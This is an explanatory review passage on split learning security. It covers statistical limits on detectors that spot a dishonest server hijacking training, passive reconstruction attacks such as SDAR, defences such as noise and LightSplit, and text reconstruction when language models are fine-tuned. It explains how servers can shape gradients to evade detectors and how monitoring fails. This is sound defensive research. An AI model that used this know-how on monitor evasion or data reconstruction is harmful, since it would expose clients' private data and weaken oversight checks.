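A detector's limit depends on the information it uses. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, points out that a check usually uses a few selected variables, whose distributions set its limit. Reducing gradients to a score can shrink the distance between honest and malicious runs but cannot increase it. A poorly chosen score can lose almost all of that distance, as when the client's own classifier performed about equally well after honest and random-label training.

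Combining many observations increases the distance between honest and attacked runs, provided that each observation differs at least slightly under attack. The table is based on independent, bell-shaped scores whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation under attack, and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Scores combined | Total variation distance | Upper limit on detection | Detection by the best possible test |
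|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 40% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 91% | 87% |

The client can also increase the distance by changing what it sends, as SplitGuard does with wrong labels.

### Passive attacks

A passive server sends exactly the gradients that an honest server would send, so the distance between the two is zero. A detector that flags 2 per cent of honest servers will also flag 2 per cent of passive attackers. More gradients would not help, and neither would wrong labels, because the passive server responds to them as an honest server would.

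In SDAR, a passive attack by Zhu and colleagues, the server trains its own imitation of the client's layers on similar data, along with a decoder that turns embeddings back into pictures. Two further networks push the imitation's embeddings to resemble the client's and the decoded pictures to look real. The server keeps its official layers fixed while it trains the imitation, so those layers learn only from the client's data, as agreed. Slow replies would not reliably reveal the attack, because the server could store the embeddings and do the extra work later.

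The table gives the mean squared error for SDAR and for PCAT, an earlier passive attack, on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Client's layers, out of 20 | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.057 |

SDAR did better against a client with 15 layers than PCAT did against a client with nine. SDAR's error at 15 layers rose only from 0.021 to 0.026 when the server did not know the design of the client's layers. Keeping the labels private did not prevent the attack. In the U-shaped arrangement, the server reconstructed the pictures and inferred about 98 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels.

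In 2026, Cihangiroglu and colleagues reran SDAR on the easier split, with nine layers on the client's side, and measured a structural similarity of 0.83 between the private images and the reconstructions.

Attacks on finished models have also improved. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs ImageNet pictures from the embeddings a device sends to a server to get a prediction. The attacker needs fewer than 4,096 pictures paired with their embeddings, less than a third of a per cent of the ImageNet training set. Because this attack happens after training, it could still work against a client that successfully checked its server throughout training.

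### When honest training changes

A threshold can fail even against an attack that is easy to detect if honest scores have shifted since the client set it. Suppose low scores are suspicious and honest scores in rehearsal follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.80 then gives a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent. The other rows show how the same threshold would perform under different conditions.

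| Honest scores in the real training | Mean | Standard deviation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in rehearsal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Slightly lower, perhaps because the data are harder | 0.875 | 0.05 | 6.7% |
| More variable, perhaps because the model is different | 0.90 | 0.08 | 10.6% |
| Lower, perhaps at a later stage of training | 0.85 | 0.05 | 15.9% |
| Much lower | 0.80 | 0.05 | 50% |

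SplitOut's false alarms in every honest run during the second pass were an extreme case of this.

Scores can also rise, which is harder to notice. Suppose that attacked runs average 0.70 with the same standard deviation, so the threshold catches 97.7 per cent of them. If honest and attacked scores both rise by 0.05, the detection rate falls to 84 per cent. False alarms almost disappear, so the client has no sign of a problem.

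Total variation distance limits this damage too. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a conformal guarantee can weaken by at most the distance between the calibration conditions and the new ones. In the 15.9 per cent row, the distance is 0.38, so the false alarm rate could have reached about 41 per cent with a different type of score. The client cannot calculate this limit in practice, because estimating the distance requires knowing both distributions.

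A threshold learned by pooling honest runs from many clients can also produce far more false alarms for some clients than for others. If ten hospitals share a threshold with an average false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the rate could be 20 per cent at one hospital and zero at the other nine. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) examines this problem in software that tries to recognise AI-written essays, where honest writing differs between groups of students.

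### Recalibrating, and learning from attacked runs

When conditions change, the safest response is to rehearse again under the new ones, but this takes a lot of computation and is not always possible. A client could instead update its threshold using recent scores from the real training. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) suggests giving older scores less weight, for example by multiplying a score's weight by a constant $\rho$ below 1 each time a new score arrives. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) also uses weighted past scores to set alarms for signals that change over time.

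Forgetting old scores makes it harder to reach a low false alarm rate. With weights of this kind, a new score that is more suspicious than all the earlier ones has a p-value of

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^n}>1-\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the p-value always stays above 10 per cent, however many scores the client has collected, so a client with a target of 1 per cent would never raise the alarm. It would need $\rho$ above 0.99, and would then adapt about ten times more slowly. *Beyond Validity* (2026) analyses the same problem for calibration scores that are reweighted to match new data. When a few scores carry most of the weight, the calibration set is effectively much smaller.

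Scores from real training may also come from a dishonest server. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show on nine data sets that a few attacked cases in the calibration set usually make a detector too lenient.

A single attacked run in the calibration set can greatly reduce the detection rate when the target is strict. With 99 calibration runs and a 1 per cent target, the client raises the alarm only when a new run scores below all 99. If one of the 99 was a hijack with a very low score, a new hijack must score even lower to be detected. Two hijacks of the same kind are equally likely to have the lower score, so the detection rate falls to about 50 per cent. With two hijacks in the calibration set, it falls to about a third. With 199 calibration runs, the threshold is the second-lowest score, so one hijack among them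 does little harm.

Discarding the most suspicious runs in case they were attacks can raise the false alarm rate. If all 99 runs were honest and the client discards the five with the lowest scores, the threshold moves up to what was the sixth-lowest score, and the false alarm rate rises from 1 to 6 per cent. Bashari and colleagues instead propose inspecting the most suspicious cases and removing only those confirmed as attacks. A bank can do this by investigating card payments, but a split-learning client usually cannot check whether a past server was honest, which is another reason to calibrate only on its own rehearsals.

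### Servers that adapt to the detector

A dishonest server that knows about the detector can try to make its gradients look honest. This brings the honest and dishonest distributions closer together, which lowers the highest possible detection rate. It may also make the attack less effective, because the same gradients still have to steer the client's layers towards embeddings that the server can decode.

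No one has proved that a server honest enough to pass the detector must learn little, and SDAR is strong evidence against relying on this, because it nearly matches the hijack with completely honest gradients. A server can always give up hijacking and use a passive attack instead, so a detector cannot reduce the leak below what passive attacks achieve.

### Adding noise

Since detection cannot stop a passive attack, the client has to reduce what its signals reveal. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise. It guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, usually with a small allowance for exceptions. This factor is about 1.6 for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and about 22,000 for $\varepsilon=10$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection.

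The effect depends on where the client adds the noise. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, added it to the client's weight updates. Without noise, the hijack reconstructed handwritten digits well after 10,000 steps. With $\varepsilon=10$, the reconstructions were still poor after 10,000 steps but almost clean after 100,000. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the error was much higher after 100,000 steps but still falling. They concluded that differential privacy can at most delay the hijack.

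This kind of noise keeps a finished model from memorising individual records, but it must still let the layers learn. A hijacker only needs the layers to learn, because the client still sends it exact embeddings.

A delay can still be useful, because 100,000 steps on this data set are more than 100 passes through the data, far more than most clients would need. The delay also gives a detector more time, and the client can score each gradient before adding noise to its own update. But the client would have to rehearse with the same noise, since noise changes how the network learns.

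Adding noise to the exchanged signals themselves worked better in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023). The method randomly sets some numbers in the embedding to zero and adds noise to the rest. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon=4$, the hijack's error was 1.92, compared with 0.02 without protection, and stayed that high after 9,000 passes. Accuracy fell from 98.0 to 94.1 per cent.

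The effect may have been small because this was vertical learning and each party held half of every picture. The party with the labels could probably recognise many digits from its own half, however noisy the other party's embeddings were. In ordinary split learning, the server holds no part of the picture. Zhu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is unusable there, because a strong guarantee would require the client to send nearly the same embedding for every picture.

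Protection was also weaker on film ratings, where the hijack's error fell from 4.5 with $\varepsilon=1$ to 0.1 with $\varepsilon=8$. Mao and colleagues did not test SDAR, and the passive attack they did test hardly worked even without a defence. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the attacks that detectors cannot catch.

### Sending less information

The client can also train its layers to produce embeddings that are less related to the pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested this method, called decorrelation, against SDAR on CIFAR-100. A moderate setting raised the attack's error from 0.022 to 0.041 and lowered accuracy on the training pictures from 96 to 94 per cent. Doubling the setting raised the error only to 0.043, while accuracy fell to 75 per cent. The attack remained effective because the server could train its imitation with the same defence.

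In LightSplit (Cihangiroglu et al., 2026), the client multiplies each embedding $z$ by a fixed random matrix and sends the shorter list $\tilde z=R^\top z$, which discards part of the embedding. The server can calculate $R\tilde z$ to return to the original length, but this does not restore what the client discarded. For example, if an embedding has two numbers and the client sends only the first, the server cannot tell (3, 4) from (3, −7).

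The table shows results for the version that uses this fixed calculation. The similarity is between private CIFAR-10 pictures and SDAR's reconstructions.

| Reduction in numbers sent | Similarity under SDAR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 87.2% | 59.5% |
| 8-fold | 0.52 | 83.5% | 52.8% |
| 16-fold | 0.46 | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| 32-fold | 0.35 | 82.0% | 51.3% |

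Most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 comes with the first eightfold reduction, so a client that accepts that reduction has good reason to go further. On CIFAR-100 the network kept about 86 per cent of its original accuracy, or 88 per cent when the server trained extra layers to expand the embeddings. Both figures are lower than the one in the paper's summary, which is over 95 per cent at up to 32-fold reduction. The similarity and accuracy figures come from different networks, so the table does not show the exact trade-off for either.

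An optional penalty pulls the embeddings of each class together, so that they carry less detail about individual pictures. With an eightfold reduction, a weak penalty lowered the similarity from 0.52 to 0.37, but a penalty ten times as strong left it at 0.53, although another measure of visual likeness improved. When each client kept its own first layers instead of sharing them, even the weak penalty could reduce accuracy by a third or more.

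LightSplit has no formal privacy guarantee, and the server can still learn what a typical member of each class looks like. It also does not address hijacking, which Cihangiroglu and colleagues leave to detectors. To protect itself from both kinds of attack, a client would have to combine LightSplit with a detector. That should be possible, since random projections roughly preserve the distances and angles that the detectors measure, but the client would need to recalibrate its threshold on the shorter gradients.

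*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) disguises embeddings of medical images with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise. Its tests used only attackers trained on first-round embeddings. An attacker that collected embeddings over many rounds and adjusted to the defence might do better.

Homomorphic encryption would hide the embeddings completely, because the server would compute on data it cannot read. But Zhu and colleagues consider it far too slow for training deep networks.

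### Language models and deployed systems

None of the papers that introduced SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut includes a test on a language model or in a collaboration between real organisations, so the published false alarm rates for SplitGuard and SplitOut come entirely from simulations. The networks used to test attacks and defences were also small compared with large language models, which have billions of weights. The network that Zhu and colleagues attacked has about 274,000, and the ResNet-18 in the LightSplit tests has about 11 million.

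Split learning is already used in language research. Shabbir and colleagues cite an application to BERT, an older language model. Liu and colleagues review attacks that reconstruct private text while a client fine-tunes an existing model on its own data. Some of these attacks search for text that would produce the observed embeddings or gradients, and others train a network to reverse the client's layers.

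The detectors would need changes to work in this setting. SplitOut's client would have to do its trial training with the entire language model, which it may be unable to run. Gradients Scrutinizer would have to treat each possible next word as a class, so most of its same-label pairs would come from a few very common words. SplitGuard could still send wrong words as labels, but the model already predicts text well when fine-tuning begins, so its scores might settle much sooner than they did on photographs. The hijack could behave differently, because fine-tuning often leaves most of the client's weights fixed, so the server can change fewer of them. Fixed weights would not hinder passive attacks, and a server that has its own copy of the original model would start with a close imitation of the client's layers.
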